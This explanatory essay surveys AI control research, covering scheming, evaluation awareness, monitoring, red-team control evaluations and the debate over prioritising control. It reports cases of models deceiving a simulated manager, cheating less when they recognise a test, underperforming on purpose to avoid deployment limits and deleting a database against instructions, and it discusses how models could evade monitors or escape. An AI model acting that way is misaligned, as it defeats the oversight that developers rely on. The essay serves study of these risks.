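# AI control as a separate safety agenda, and the survey that found no control papers from leading AI companies

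## Why developers cannot yet confirm that an AI system is aligned

AI safety research aims to keep advanced AI systems from causing large-scale harm, whether by accident or through misuse. One part of it, alignment, tries to make an AI system inclined to act as its developer intends. A newer part, AI control, develops measures to prevent serious harm from a system even if it is misaligned and works against them. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI are labs, meaning companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) sorted 80 safety papers from these three labs into eleven categories and found none on control. The case for control research rests on the fact that no lab can yet confirm that a system it has trained is aligned.

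Suppose a shop owner hires a cashier and wants every sale to go through the till. A cashier who wants the same thing is aligned with the owner, even after giving a customer the wrong change by mistake. A cashier who knows the rule but pockets some of the takings is misaligned. A cashier who rings up every sale for a year because the owner is watching and a clean record will earn the keys to the safe is scheming, which means behaving well under observation in order to pursue other goals later. During that year, the owner sees the same behavior an honest cashier would show.

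Delaney and colleagues apply the word "misaligned" to AI in the same way, to a model inclined to act in ways it knows its developer does not want. The knowledge requirement separates misalignment from error. They cite a 2023 experiment by Scheurer, Balesni and Hobbhahn in which OpenAI's model GPT-4 played a stock trader in a simulation, with instructions to make money and obey the law. The model traded on an insider tip, reasoned that it should not reveal this, and gave its simulated manager a false explanation. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), an assessment written with guidance from more than 100 experts, uses the term more broadly, for any propensity to behave in ways that conflict with the intentions of developers, users or society. The narrower meaning matters for control because a system can hide its misalignment only if it has some grasp of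 what its developer wants. "Knowing" here refers to what a system's outputs reveal, and leaves open whether the system experiences anything.

A lab can produce a misaligned model without anyone intending it, because developers do not write a model's goals down. They reward some outputs over others, and training adjusts billions of internal numbers until the rewarded outputs become more likely. Bengio and colleagues describe two ways this can go wrong. First, the reward may be a poor stand-in for what the developer wanted. In one experiment, feedback on answers made AI systems better at convincing human evaluators that the answers were correct, but no better at producing correct ones. Second, the model may generalize wrongly from its training. Researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that always lay in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old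 spot. Before the move, the agent would have scored the same whether it had learned to fetch the coin or to go to the spot. The researchers knew to move the coin, but a lab testing a general-purpose model has no list of the changes that would expose a wrongly learned goal.

### What good behaviour in tests leaves open

Labs judge the safety of their models largely by looking for dangerous behaviour and failing to find it. Some tests measure dangerous capabilities, such as the ability to help design a weapon. Others, which Delaney and colleagues call alignment evaluations, measure whether a model tends to use its capabilities for harm. Developers can draw a definite conclusion from a bad result, but a good result is much harder to interpret because they have to infer from a limited set of situations how the model will behave in all the situations it meets in use.

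Benchmarks can miss unsafe behavior even in models that are not deceptive. Bengio and colleagues cite a study in which researchers adjusted language models to sound warm and empathetic. The models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as giving unsafe medical advice or promoting conspiracy theories, yet they scored about as well on standard benchmarks as the unadjusted models. In a medical study covering more than 300,000 real interactions, models with strong benchmark results still gave some clinically unsafe or ambiguous answers.

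Scheming would weaken the evidence further. Delaney and colleagues compare it with the conduct of Volkswagen, whose cars produced fewer emissions in environmental tests than on the road. Repeating the official test would not have exposed the difference, since the cars did well under those conditions. AI developers would face a harder problem in one respect. Volkswagen's engineers had written software that recognized when a car was being tested, and an investigator could look for it. If a language model had a similar rule, it would have come from training rather than from a programmer, and it would lie somewhere among the model's parameters, where people cannot yet reliably read it.

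In 2024 Delaney and colleagues presented this worry as speculative. Models now often recognise tests, which is one of its preconditions. Bengio and colleagues reproduce reasoning from an evaluation in which OpenAI's o3 model wrote that it might be in a test and then discussed whether to perform badly on purpose. In June 2026 Chow (2026) reported in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* that Chinese models had gone within months from almost never recognising tests to doing so nearly as often as American ones. Anthropic looked for this recognition inside Claude Mythos 5.2, one of its most capable models. In 43% of the transcripts from an automated audit, its tools linked an internal representation of the situation as a test to a concrete choice the model made, up from 36% for the earlier Claude Opus 5.5. These figures are from Anthropic's documentation, cited in *Anthropic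 should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* by cheema (2026), who objects that the company gives little or no estimate of how much, or in which direction, this awareness changed the model's behaviour.

*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) tries to measure that effect using a task with a tempting shortcut built in. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when an added line said the task belonged to a benchmark measuring agent behaviour. The same line lowered the cheating rate of the previous version, Fable 5.1, only slightly, from 57% to 53%. The result comes from a couple of days' work, and peralice calls it very tentative.

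*Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026), from OpenAI, compared how six models acted in safety tests and in similar situations in real use. All six did worse in the tests. Telling an agent that it was in an evaluation made no significant difference. Correct and incorrect descriptions of the evaluation's purpose shifted its results substantially in opposite directions. This is broadly consistent with the Fable 5.2 result, since the line that cut the cheating rate also described what the benchmark measured.

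None of this is evidence of scheming. A scheming system would behave better in tests than in use, and the six models behaved worse in tests. But a score that depends on what a model takes the test to be about is a poor forecast of its behaviour in use, and a developer who relies on it may expect the model to behave better or worse than it will. OpenAI has begun to track the gap between tests and real use directly, which should help with everyday behaviour but cannot help with a system that is waiting for an opportunity that has not yet arisen in ordinary use.

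A developer might instead try to show that a model is incapable of scheming, whatever its goals. The Google DeepMind paper *Evaluating frontier models for stealth and situational awareness* tests for two abilities that it treats as prerequisites for scheming: working out facts about one's own deployment, and reasoning about how to get round oversight. It argues that a model that fails these tests very likely could not scheme successfully in deployment, and applies this argument to the Gemini models that were the latest at the time. The argument holds only while models keep failing, and models are getting better at recognising tests. It also assumes that models try to do well on the tests. In experiments that Bengio and colleagues cite, models scored lower than usual on capability tests when told that high scores would lead to restrictions on their deployment.

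### What researchers can read inside a model

If a model's behaviour does not show whether it is aligned, a developer can try to use interpretability research, which aims to turn the model's internal numbers into something people can understand. A complete method would let a developer check a model's goals without relying on its behaviour. Bengio and colleagues explain that this is difficult because a model has billions or trillions of parameters and spreads its information across many of them, so researchers often cannot trace how an input led to an output. The available techniques require major simplifying assumptions and can mislead people who use them incorrectly.

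Interpretability tools can still find things that tests miss. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues at Anthropic, 2026) describes a tool made of two language models. The first turns a snapshot of another model's internal activity into plain text, and the second tries to rebuild the snapshot from that text alone. Training rewards the pair when the rebuilt snapshot matches the original, which encourages the first model to include information about the activity in its text. During an audit before the release of Claude Opus 4.6, the tool helped uncover cases in which the model treated a situation as a test without saying so. However, the training does not directly reward faithful explanations, and the team checked its findings with independent methods.

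An auditor can use such a tool to find a problem, but certifying that a model has none would take something close to a full account of what drives its behaviour. Two of the largest interpretability teams have turned away from seeking such an account, at least for now. In December 2025, Google DeepMind's team announced a move from ambitious reverse-engineering to practical problems, which the forum post *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Smith et al.) calls a strategic pivot. A year later, *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) described a similar shift at Anthropic, away from trying to fully understand the mechanisms of neural networks and towards work that could help safety immediately or within about 18 months.

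One reason for urgency, according to Lindsey, is that models may do more of their reasoning without writing it out as they become more capable. Much present-day monitoring, meaning checks on what an AI system does or writes for signs of harmful action, relies on the reasoning that models write out before they answer. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that the written reasoning of its GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. The British government's AI Security Institute likewise warned in *Technical primer* (December 2026) that many monitoring techniques are new, that their limits are poorly understood, and that some of the most useful ones could degrade.

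Some researchers are less cautious. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay from the interpretability company Goodfire, Cammarata argues that researchers misread early evidence as showing that models are hopelessly tangled. Cammarata blames mostly weak tools and fixable design flaws in older models, and says researchers can now understand most neurons even in models with trillions of parameters. The essay presents this as a working hypothesis. If it holds up, interpretability could advance faster than the labs' change of plan suggests. But researchers who understood what single neurons do would still be far from able to judge what a whole system would do with an opportunity it has never had.

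In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues wrote that computer scientists could not give robust, quantifiable assurances that an AI system would avoid specific harmful behaviours, although mature safety-critical industries often have to meet thresholds for such assurances. Judging by the updates from December, this is still true, but some of their statements about what AI can do quickly became outdated.

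### Who does safety research, and in what form it appears

Labs do a large share of this work and have a clear advantage in access to their own internal systems, which are often more capable than anything they have released. Non-profits such as Redwood Research, METR and FAR.AI also work on it, as do universities, government institutes and a few start-ups. In April 2026, FAR.AI and Redwood Research hosted a meeting on control for 200 researchers, engineers and policy staff. FAR.AI's summary of the event, *ControlConf 2026* (2026), lists speakers from OpenAI, Anthropic, METR, Carnegie Mellon University and the AI Security Institute. Delaney and colleagues suggest that interpretability may suit universities well, because better techniques do not require the largest models and the results are well suited to papers. The AI Security Institute develops safety tests and runs them on models from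 the leading labs.

Safety research appears in several forms, and any count of it depends on which forms it includes. The traditional form is a peer-reviewed conference paper. Researchers also post preprints on arXiv, a public server, without waiting for peer review. Much of the research never becomes a paper. Google DeepMind's team published its change of direction on LessWrong, a discussion forum. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) presented an improved interpretability tool in *Circuits Updates*, a series of informal notes that Anthropic's team asks readers to treat like a colleague's remarks at a lab meeting. Some of those notes cover points that the team never expects to write up as a paper. OpenAI's alignment website has separate sections for research posts and reports of misaligned behaviour, and links to its system cards, which are documents describing how a lab tested a model and what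 it found.

Companies leave other work unpublished because it might help a competitor or a hostile government, or sometimes because nobody wants to write it up. Outsiders cannot tell how much of this research exists.

Meanwhile, people are already using these systems. The AI Security Institute points out that they help speed up AI research, and that organisations may use them in settings such as financial services and critical national infrastructure, where wide access raises the potential harm from a wrong action. A lab could keep every model out of use until someone can verify alignment, but it would lose everything the models might do in the meantime. It could also take good test results at face value. Control researchers start by asking what else a developer can do with a useful system whose alignment it cannot confirm.

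## What control research aims to do and how it differs from alignment research

Control researchers would let the developer use such a system, but under restrictions that assume it might be misaligned. The shop owner who cannot tell an honest cashier from a patient thief can still run the shop by keeping the key to the safe, counting the till every evening and having a second employee approve large refunds. These rules limit how much a thief could steal while only slightly slowing an honest cashier.

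Redwood Research's *The case for ensuring that powerful AIs are controlled* defines control more exactly. A lab has control when even a model working against the lab's safety measures could not find and carry out a strategy with more than a small chance of causing an unacceptable outcome, such as hacking the lab's data centre. Control therefore depends on both the model and its surroundings. The same model might be under control in a closed test environment but not with administrator access to the company's servers.

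A lab could meet this standard by switching everything off, so the definition must also cover usefulness. *AI Control*, an explainer from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), describes the goal as getting useful work out of AI agents even when they intentionally misbehave. Researchers therefore judge a set of measures by how much useful work it allows under normal conditions and by how well it prevents harm on the worst-case assumption that the model is misaligned.

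Redwood Research wants labs to use the first AI systems capable enough to reduce the risk from later ones, for instance by greatly speeding up safety research. Leike (2025), in *Should we control AI instead of aligning it?*, distinguishes two reasons a lab may want control. It may want to use a model it does not trust or, more modestly, to have a backup in case a model is less aligned than it believes. Imperfect measures are still useful as a backup, but a lab that knowingly uses an untrustworthy model needs them to work. BlueDot Impact, which runs courses on AI safety, adds that a lab that observed a controlled model trying to escape would have strong evidence of danger to show governments.

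The measures themselves fall into a few families:

- Limits on access reduce what a model could damage in the first place.
- Monitoring helps a developer notice harmful actions, including ones that nobody predicted.
- Human review puts a person's judgement in front of actions that look suspicious or would be hard to undo.
- Ways of stopping a system let the developer cut short an action or withdraw the model altogether.

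Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, point out that stopping a model can be difficult because it may be controlling something that needs constant adjustment. For example, if someone takes a self-driving car's computer offline on a motorway, something else must drive the car.

### From boxing to control

The idea of restraining an AI system is older than language models. Earlier writers discussed "boxing", or sealing a powerful system off from the world. Transformer's *What I learned roleplaying as a rogue AI* traces the present split between alignment and control to Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, which distinguished "motivation selection" from "capability control". Most alignment researchers distrusted boxing because, as Carlsmith explains in *Controlling the options AIs can pursue*, they expected a superintelligent system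 to use strategies that people could neither anticipate nor recognise as they happened.

Redwood Research coined the term "AI control" in a December 2023 paper that tested safety measures on programming tasks, on the assumption that the model was trying to defeat them. Redwood published an essay making the wider case for control on the forum LessWrong in January 2024 and on its own blog that May.

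### How the two approaches compare

| | Alignment | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Assumption about the model | Training can give it the intended inclinations | It may be misaligned and work against the measures |
| What the developer changes | The model, mostly through training | Mostly the surroundings: permissions, checks and responses |
| What counts as success | The model does not attempt serious harm | No attempt ends in serious harm |
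| How to test for success | Look for evidence of the model's inclinations | Try to defeat the measures |
| When it stops working | When the inclinations fail to carry over to new situations | When the model becomes too capable for those checking it |

A lab can plan as if its model is misaligned without believing that it is. Google DeepMind's later control roadmap makes this assumption for security planning, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind prepares for rogue AI agents* (2026). Redwood Research compares this approach with ordinary corporate security. A company that takes security seriously cannot prove that every employee is loyal, so it tries to stay secure even if a few of them are working for someone else.

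Planning for the worst case also covers some problems that don't involve scheming. An outsider might tamper with training data so that a model behaves dangerously under certain conditions, which CSET counts among the main threats that control researchers consider. Speakers at the 2026 control conference discussed models that mostly optimize for scoring well on the current task. Such a model might do careless work wherever checking is hard, even if it has no long-term plan.

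Carlsmith distinguishes between changing an AI system's motivations and changing its options. This is clearer than distinguishing between the model and its surroundings, because some changes to the model, such as removing dangerous knowledge, restrict its options. Carlsmith's category of changing options is also wider than Redwood's category of control, since it includes rewarding an AI system for cooperating.

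Control and alignment research differ most in what counts as success. Redwood Research considers it a success to catch a model misbehaving, because the lab then knows it has a serious problem and is much more likely to shut the model down. An alignment researcher would regard the same event as proof of failure. A lab can also have complete control over a model that remains misaligned and does mediocre work.

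People set different thresholds for unacceptable harm. *AI Control with Buck Shlegeris and Ryan Greenblatt* (Filan, 2024) introduced control to podcast listeners as ensuring that AI systems could not take over the world even if they were trying to. CSET's list of concerns starts with a much less severe case, in which an agent deleted a software company's live database against explicit instructions. Shah and colleagues consider only catastrophic outcomes, partly because these are easier to define than everything a developer might dislike.

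Redwood Research does not expect its control methods to work for arbitrarily powerful systems, and Carlsmith likewise sees control as most promising for systems short of superintelligence. The people and weaker models that a lab can trust have fixed abilities, and once the gap between them and the strongest model grows too wide, they can no longer check its work or tell whether the control measures still hold. Alignment has no such built-in limit, because a model with the right inclinations does not become dangerous merely by being hard to check. But developers would have trouble training such a model, since training also depends on somebody judging its outputs, which becomes harder as the gap widens.

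For this reason, many people describe control as a way to give alignment research more time. Google DeepMind may need control for longer than that. The company acknowledges in its roadmap that the alignment problem may never be fully solved, according to Fortune's *Google DeepMind unveils plan to protect itself from its own rogue AI* (2026).

### Turning a question about motives into one about capabilities

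FAR.AI's conference summary, *ControlConf 2026*, says the most valuable thing about control is that it changes the question developers ask, from whether a model wants to cause harm to whether it can defeat a particular defence. Experiments can answer the second question more easily, because a developer can push a model to attack a defence and record how far it gets.

Control researchers do this with a red team, a group of people who play the adversary. Shah and colleagues describe this approach as an extension of the tests that labs already run against misuse, except that the red team plays the model instead of a malicious user. It instructs or retrains the model to attempt a harmless stand-in for real damage. The result supports a claim about safety only if the red team is at least as good at finding attacks as a scheming model would be. Redwood Research thinks this is realistic for the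 first highly useful systems. A red team can learn from a failed attack and try again, while a model that fails once may have revealed that it is scheming.

Redwood Research treats the labs' existing tests for dangerous capabilities as a special case of control evaluation, with no safeguards in place. If the model cannot do serious harm even then, the developer needs no further argument. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) lists this "total inability" as one of four kinds of argument that a developer could give for a system's safety. The others are sufficiently strong control measures, the trustworthiness of a system that could cause harm, and, for much more powerful systems, the judgement of credible AI advisers. A developer that can no longer argue that its model is unable to cause serious harm can turn to control without first showing that the model is trustworthy.

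Control research cannot ignore models' motives entirely. A lab that uses AI models to check other AI models has to decide which of them it can trust, because the checker might cooperate with the model it is checking. Redwood Research again decides based on capabilities, and by default trusts only models too weak to scheme. Tests also may not reveal everything a model can do. Leike warns that if a developer underestimates the model, the measures may add very little safety.

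FAR.AI also distinguishes between control as an approach to risk assessment and control as a class of techniques that might pass such an assessment. For example, requiring approval for large changes to a company's software is an old security technique. Finding out whether the approval process would hold against a capable model trying to get around it is a control assessment. Engineers can therefore build useful control techniques without carrying out an assessment, and an assessment can show that a well-established technique does not work.

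### An illustrative calculation

Redwood Research argues that a scheming model can cause a catastrophe only if both alignment and control have failed. Some invented numbers show what this implies. The risk of serious harm from a misaligned model is the chance that the model is misaligned, multiplied by the chance that it causes serious harm if it is. Suppose that the chance of misalignment is 10% and that a misaligned model would cause serious harm half the time:

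10% × 50% = 5%

Alignment research that halved the chance of misalignment would halve the risk:

5% × 50% = 2.5%

Control measures that cut the chance of harm from a misaligned model to 5% would reduce the risk much further:

10% × 5% = 0.5%

A lab that did both would reach 0.25%. Control looks better only because the example assumes a tenfold improvement from control and a twofold one from alignment. If control had only halved the chance of harm, it would also have given 2.5%. By this formula, the better approach is the one that achieves the larger proportional cut for a given effort, and researchers disagree about which one that is.

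The product can also mislead a lab that reuses it for a new model, because the 5% chance of harm applies to one model under one set of measures. If the lab kept the same measures for a more capable successor, and the chance of harm rose to 40%, the risk would rise to 4%, eight times the old figure, even though the successor was no more likely to be misaligned.

The chance of harm is also hard to measure. Redwood Research estimates that when a control evaluation puts the chance of catastrophe below 1% if the model is scheming, the real chance is probably 5% to 20%, because the evaluation may have failed. If there is a 10% chance that the model is scheming, a lab would report an overall risk below 0.1%, when the actual risk would probably be 0.5% to 2%.

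Finally, the lab's own decisions can link the two chances. Suppose a lab trusts its control measures enough to deploy a model that has a 40% chance of misalignment and that it would otherwise have held back. Even if the measures work as well as before, the risk is 40% × 5%, or 2%. That is four times the risk from the original model under the same measures, and most of the benefit over better alignment alone is lost.

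### Google DeepMind's two lines of defence

In April 2025 Google DeepMind built the same division into its safety strategy. The strategy concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), which Shah and colleagues define as AI that at least matches the top 1% of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks. They identify four sources of harm: misuse, misalignment, honest mistakes and the interaction of many actors. They focus on the first two.

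Shah and colleagues plan two lines of defence against misalignment. Model-level measures should produce an aligned model, through better judgements of its outputs and training on a wide range of situations. System-level measures should limit the damage if that fails. For these, they borrow from computer security and treat the AI system as an untrusted insider, with its own identity, restricted permissions and a record of what it does. They expect this to be easier than with people in one respect, because an AI agent usually has a narrower job than an employee, so a company can give it much narrower access. They describe their thinking about this part as particularly tentative.

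Not every system-level measure is a control measure. Shah and colleagues also use both model-level and system-level measures against misuse, for example by training a model to refuse dangerous requests and by monitoring what users ask for. Leike notes that many companies already monitor their traffic with automated checks. These checks look for harmful users, whereas a control measure has to work when the adversary is the model.

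Shah and colleagues also want monitoring to use different techniques from training, since its main purpose is to catch what training missed. A lab that used the same faulty judge for both could train a misaligned model and then fail to notice its misbehaviour for the same reason. In the calculation above, the chance of harm would be highest for the models whose flaws training had missed.

In its roadmap, Google DeepMind (2026) keeps alignment as the primary defence and adds a layer of security that treats its internal agents as potentially misaligned. The company compares this arrangement to a driving instructor with dual controls.

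### Research that serves both aims

Cutting a model off from the internet is clearly control research, since it limits what the model can do without changing what it is inclined to do. A new method of training a model to be honest is clearly alignment research, since it adds no such limits and works on the model's inclinations. Much of the technical research in between can serve either purpose.

Scalable oversight, for example, covers methods that help people judge work they could not reliably check on their own, usually with AI assistance. During training, a developer can use these judgements to reward good outputs, which is alignment work. After training, the same methods can help reviewers spot harmful actions, which is control work. Shah and colleagues treat these uses separately when they argue that a system is safe, because good supervision during training and good monitoring during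 deployment support different conclusions.

Interpretability could likewise help a developer check a model's goals or provide a warning signal while the model is working. Researchers disagree about how far control should depend on it. Shah and colleagues want monitors to use every useful source of information, including a model's internal activity. Redwood Research would leave such evidence out of control evaluations, because relying on it requires assumptions about what scheming looks like inside a model, and these may be wrong. A lab could follow both pieces of advice by monitoring internal activity but not counting that monitoring as a safeguard when it estimates the risk.

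With monitoring, the two aims can conflict. A developer who catches a model misbehaving will want to train the behaviour out. Shah and colleagues warn that using the monitor as a training signal could teach the model to hide the behaviour from the monitor. The monitor might then raise fewer alarms and become a less reliable control measure, without the model being any better aligned.

Because of this overlap, people who classify research have to choose where one agenda ends and another begins. Shallow Review, a catalogue of safety research, lists control, safeguards and the monitoring of models' written reasoning as three separate agendas, although a lab might use all three to contain the same model.

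### Other meanings of "control"

Older books use the word "control" more broadly. Stuart Russell's *Human Compatible* (2019) is subtitled *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, but much of it concerns the goals people give machines, which researchers would now classify as alignment.

Control theory is the mathematics of steering a system towards a desired state, often by measuring what the system does and correcting it, as a thermostat does with a room's temperature. Engineers use it to work out whether a system will remain stable and how much disturbance it can tolerate. Perrier (2025) argues in *Out of Control* that alignment research should make far more use of this mathematics. Perrier objects that existing work, including experiments on AI control, mostly produces observations about specific models, with few formal guarantees that would carry over to others.

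ControlAI, a campaign group with a similar name, has no particular connection with the technical research that Redwood Research named AI control. The group works to persuade lawmakers, and since November 2024 it has briefed more than 150 British parliamentarians on the risk of human extinction from superintelligent AI. Ahmed (2026), in *Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat*, reported that Luciana Berger, a member of the House of Lords, was leading the push for such recognition through the group.

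## The arguments for and against treating control as a priority

In January 2024, Redwood Research argued that control deserves at least about as much investment as alignment. Critics who share its worry about misaligned AI have replied that control addresses a small part of the danger, or could even increase it. Most of this debate took place in forum posts and their comments.

### The case its proponents make

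Proponents argue that control matters because a lab might build very capable systems without knowing whether they are aligned. In 2025, Redwood's chief executive, Buck Shlegeris, said on the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, that he would be surprised if developers could get the probability of scheming below 5% by the time AI systems do most of the research inside AI companies. He also doubted that a company would then refuse to deploy them, since a less careful competitor might be close behind or governments might have failed to agree on a slowdown. He complained that many people who want to measure whether AI systems are misaligned have no plan for what to do if the answer is "maybe" or "yes", and he offered control as that plan.

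Researchers can also start work on control with current models, without first finding one that schemes. A red team can use an ordinary model to search for flaws in the safeguards, and the researchers fix them before the next attempt. Redwood Research compares this with the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, which protects its holdings from highly motivated thieves by constantly looking for its own weaknesses. Alignment researchers have no equivalent for scheming, because a model that behaves better after a change in training may still be scheming.

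Redwood's claim that labs need no fundamental breakthrough depends on the order in which AI systems pass three thresholds:

- A system is transformatively useful once it could substantially reduce the risk from later systems, for instance by making research and development about 30 times faster.
- It is very dangerous once it could cause an existential catastrophe, such as human extinction, if nobody took countermeasures.
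- It is uncontrollable once no affordable set of measures would hold it.

Redwood expects useful systems to be dangerous as well, because a system needs planning, programming skill and an understanding of its own situation to be either. It expects uncontrollable systems to come later. Such a system would probably have to be far better than people at something like hacking or persuasion, and a system that good at everything would have been transformatively useful earlier. After systems become useful and dangerous but before they become uncontrollable, labs could use control methods that already exist or need only ordinary engineering.

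Redwood admits that one step in its argument is hard to justify briefly, namely that a system without such extreme skills would struggle to get past careful control. Its confidence comes from thinking through many cases. It also warns that the argument weakens if models come to reason at length in ways that people cannot read. Later reports from Anthropic and OpenAI about their newest models suggest that this is starting to happen.

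The main benefit would be faster safety research. Redwood illustrates this with a calculation. Suppose that people working without AI would need 30 years to make all existing safety research obsolete, and that a lab needs three months to set up its control measures. With a system that speeds up research 30 times, the lab would need:

30 years ÷ 30 + 3 months = 15 months

A system that speeds up the research 3,000 times would finish it in less than four days, but the lab would still need the three months of preparation. This second system is a hundred times faster than the first, yet it shortens the total wait only by a factor of about five, and it might be much more dangerous. Redwood concludes that a lab could do most of what it needs with the weaker system.

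But a lab may not get 15 months. Redwood thinks the first uncontrollable system could come only six months or a year after the first useful one if companies build as fast as they can. Several talks at *ControlConf 2026* used a forecast with a similar gap. In its faster scenario, AI automates programming by mid-2028, and superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, arrives by mid-2029. Redwood's plan therefore also depends on the leading labs delaying more powerful systems, preferably for several years.

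### Whether most of the danger comes later

In *The Case Against AI Control Research* (January 2025), the alignment researcher John Wentworth considers it sensible to put the chance that early AI systems scheme successfully at 2% to 20%. But he expects most of the danger to come from superintelligence, and control researchers do not claim that their methods would work on a superintelligent system. In his view, early systems matter mainly for whether they help people solve the alignment problems of their successors.

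Shlegeris replied that this was a reasonable account of control's limitations but a poor argument for giving control less than, say, 20% of safety research effort. He thinks stopping early systems from escaping or sabotaging research is robustly good, but he does not present control as a complete plan.

One reader of Wentworth's post put invented numbers on the disagreement. Suppose that the risk of catastrophe is 10% from early systems and 99% from superintelligence. The chance of surviving both is:

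90% × 1% = 0.9%

The reader assumed that a billion dollars would roughly double the odds of survival at whichever stage it went to. Spent on control, it would cut the first risk to 5%:

95% × 1% = 0.95%

Spent on alignment, it would cut the second risk to 98%:

90% × 2% = 1.8%

The reader concluded that both were worth funding. But a donor with only one billion dollars would gain 18 times as much from alignment as from control, so the example supports Wentworth on priority. This result depends on assuming that the second stage is almost certain to fail and that the two kinds of research are equally productive. If each stage carried a 10% risk, the two investments would be worth the same. Redwood also disputes the assumption of equal productivity, because it considers control a much more tractable way to reduce the risk from scheming in the near term.

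The calculation treats the two stages as independent, but they may not be. Speakers at *ControlConf 2026* discussed a scenario in which an early system cannot take over by itself but hacks its data centre or sabotages its successor's alignment. Controlling the early system would then also reduce the later risk. How much this strengthens Redwood's case depends on how likely early systems are to scheme.

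About eight months later, Wentworth returned to the discussion and identified the same question. He expects scheming in early systems to be either unlikely or easy to fix compared with other problems, and Shlegeris expects the opposite. Wentworth said neither of them had argued the point in depth. Developers could learn something about it by looking for models that scheme without researchers setting them up to, and by checking whether further training removes the tendency or merely hides it. According to the conference summary, OpenAI monitors its internal coding agents and has not observed scheming. This is only mild evidence for Wentworth's view, because those agents are weaker than the systems in dispute and a capable schemer would be the hardest kind of model to catch.

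### Alignment research that looks right and is wrong

Wentworth thinks another failure is more likely than scheming. A lab asks an early AI system how to align a superintelligent one, and the system produces what he calls slop, work that looks fine at first glance but is wrong. The reviewers miss the mistake because they have no safe way to test the answer on a superintelligence. The lab believes it has solved the problem and goes ahead.

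He expects the same system to do well in other fields. Training can reward correct answers when people can check them, as in mathematics and programming, but otherwise it rewards answers that appeal to the evaluators' biases. The experiment described earlier, in which human feedback made answers more convincing but no more correct, shows this effect on a small scale. A system might therefore make breakthroughs in physics while producing bad alignment research.

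Shlegeris thinks control research includes part of this problem, which is getting useful research out of systems that scheme against their developers. Redwood has mostly studied how to prevent sudden catastrophes, though, because they are technically simpler. He does not count getting good research out of a system that is not scheming, so Wentworth's central case falls outside control even as its proponents define it. Shlegeris replies that bad research would be much harder to deal with if the system were also trying to deceive its reviewers.

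A lab might also give its early systems an easier task. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, discussed this with Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood in March 2024 in *How useful is “AI Control” as a framing on AI X-Risk?*. Habryka feared that labs had no concrete plan for using controlled systems slightly more capable than people. Greenblatt agreed that they needed one and said it would be embarrassing not to have it. He suggested using the systems to develop successors that people could trust with further safety work, or to improve alignment and control for the next generation. A lab could also work with governments to keep more powerful systems from being built for a long time. Such a delay would not require knowing how to align a superintelligence, so Wentworth's objection applies less to it.

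The disagreement is largely about whether people can recognise bad alignment research before they rely on it. Researchers could test this by planting subtle errors in technical reports and measuring what share reviewers find, with and without help from AI. They could also give an AI system questions whose answers they have but it does not. Poor results would support Wentworth, but good results would be harder to interpret because he also expects researchers to misjudge what such tests measure.

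Even sound research assistance could make matters worse if labs use it mainly to build more capable systems. Habryka and a commenter under Wentworth's post both raised this possibility, and the commenter thought that only an agreement to pause could stop capabilities from pulling further ahead of alignment. Shlegeris answered that the objection applies to anything that gives AI developers more options, though he said this did not make the objection wrong. Greenblatt pointed out that a scheming system might work hard on capabilities and hold back on safety, in which case control would help safety more. To tell whether control helps safety or capabilities more, outsiders would need to know how labs divide AI labour between them, and whether that division changes when control improves.

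### Risky deployment and lost warnings

Labs with better control may also deploy models they would otherwise have held back. In the earlier example, this wiped out most of the benefit. Habryka expects control researchers themselves to want more capable models, because these would give them more evidence about scheming and do more useful work. He is especially wary of plans to build very powerful systems first and decide what to do with them afterwards.

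Greenblatt said he would prefer serious limits on scaling immediately, if they were politically possible. Redwood Research likewise asks labs not to build wildly superintelligent systems while weaker ones would do. Its defence of control assumes that many risky deployments will happen anyway. Shlegeris told 80,000 Hours that people who worry about AI had come to expect more haste, less money for safety and less willingness to stop. If that expectation is right, control reduces the harm from decisions that companies would have made anyway, but it may increase the harm if they would otherwise have waited. The best evidence would be internal records of models that a lab delayed because its control measures were inadequate, or released because those measures seemed good enough.

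In *AI Control May Increase Existential Risk* (2025), Jan Kulveit raises a different concern, which he describes as mostly a guess. He argues that control makes little difference if alignment is going reasonably well. If alignment is failing, he says, control may prevent the medium-sized accidents that would have alarmed the public, but not the largest ones. He thinks existing institutions would have stopped most of the smaller incidents anyway, so control would add little protection while removing a warning.

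Kulveit compares control to a dam that can hold the floods expected every one, five or ten years but not the flood expected every fifty. Because the river looks calm, people build houses beside it. He also points to aviation, where fatal accidents led governments to act on problems experts already knew about.

The main reply to Kulveit is that a company that looks for dangerous behaviour should find more evidence of it than one that does not. Much of what a misaligned system might do, such as sabotaging research inside a lab, would never be visible from outside, so only the company could catch it. Another commenter argued that what people might build later is no reason to leave the existing houses unprotected.

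Kulveit answered that it matters who finds the evidence. He expects a company that catches its own model to announce that its safety systems worked as designed, and he asked whether any lab would really shut down in response. Redwood's argument depends on such a discovery making a shutdown much more likely.

Kulveit and his critic also expect different kinds of accident. Kulveit predicts a fairly smooth range from small to catastrophic, so preventing the smaller ones would change what the public learns. His critic expects almost no AI system to escape and kill people until it has a plausible chance of taking over, so there would be few useful warnings to lose. A growing record of moderate public accidents would support Kulveit on this point. His other premise could be tested by comparing how governments respond to incidents that companies catch and disclose and to incidents that the public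 sees for itself. Legally requiring companies to report what their control measures catch would address much of his objection, because they could no longer keep the warnings to themselves.

### Restraining a system that may have moral status

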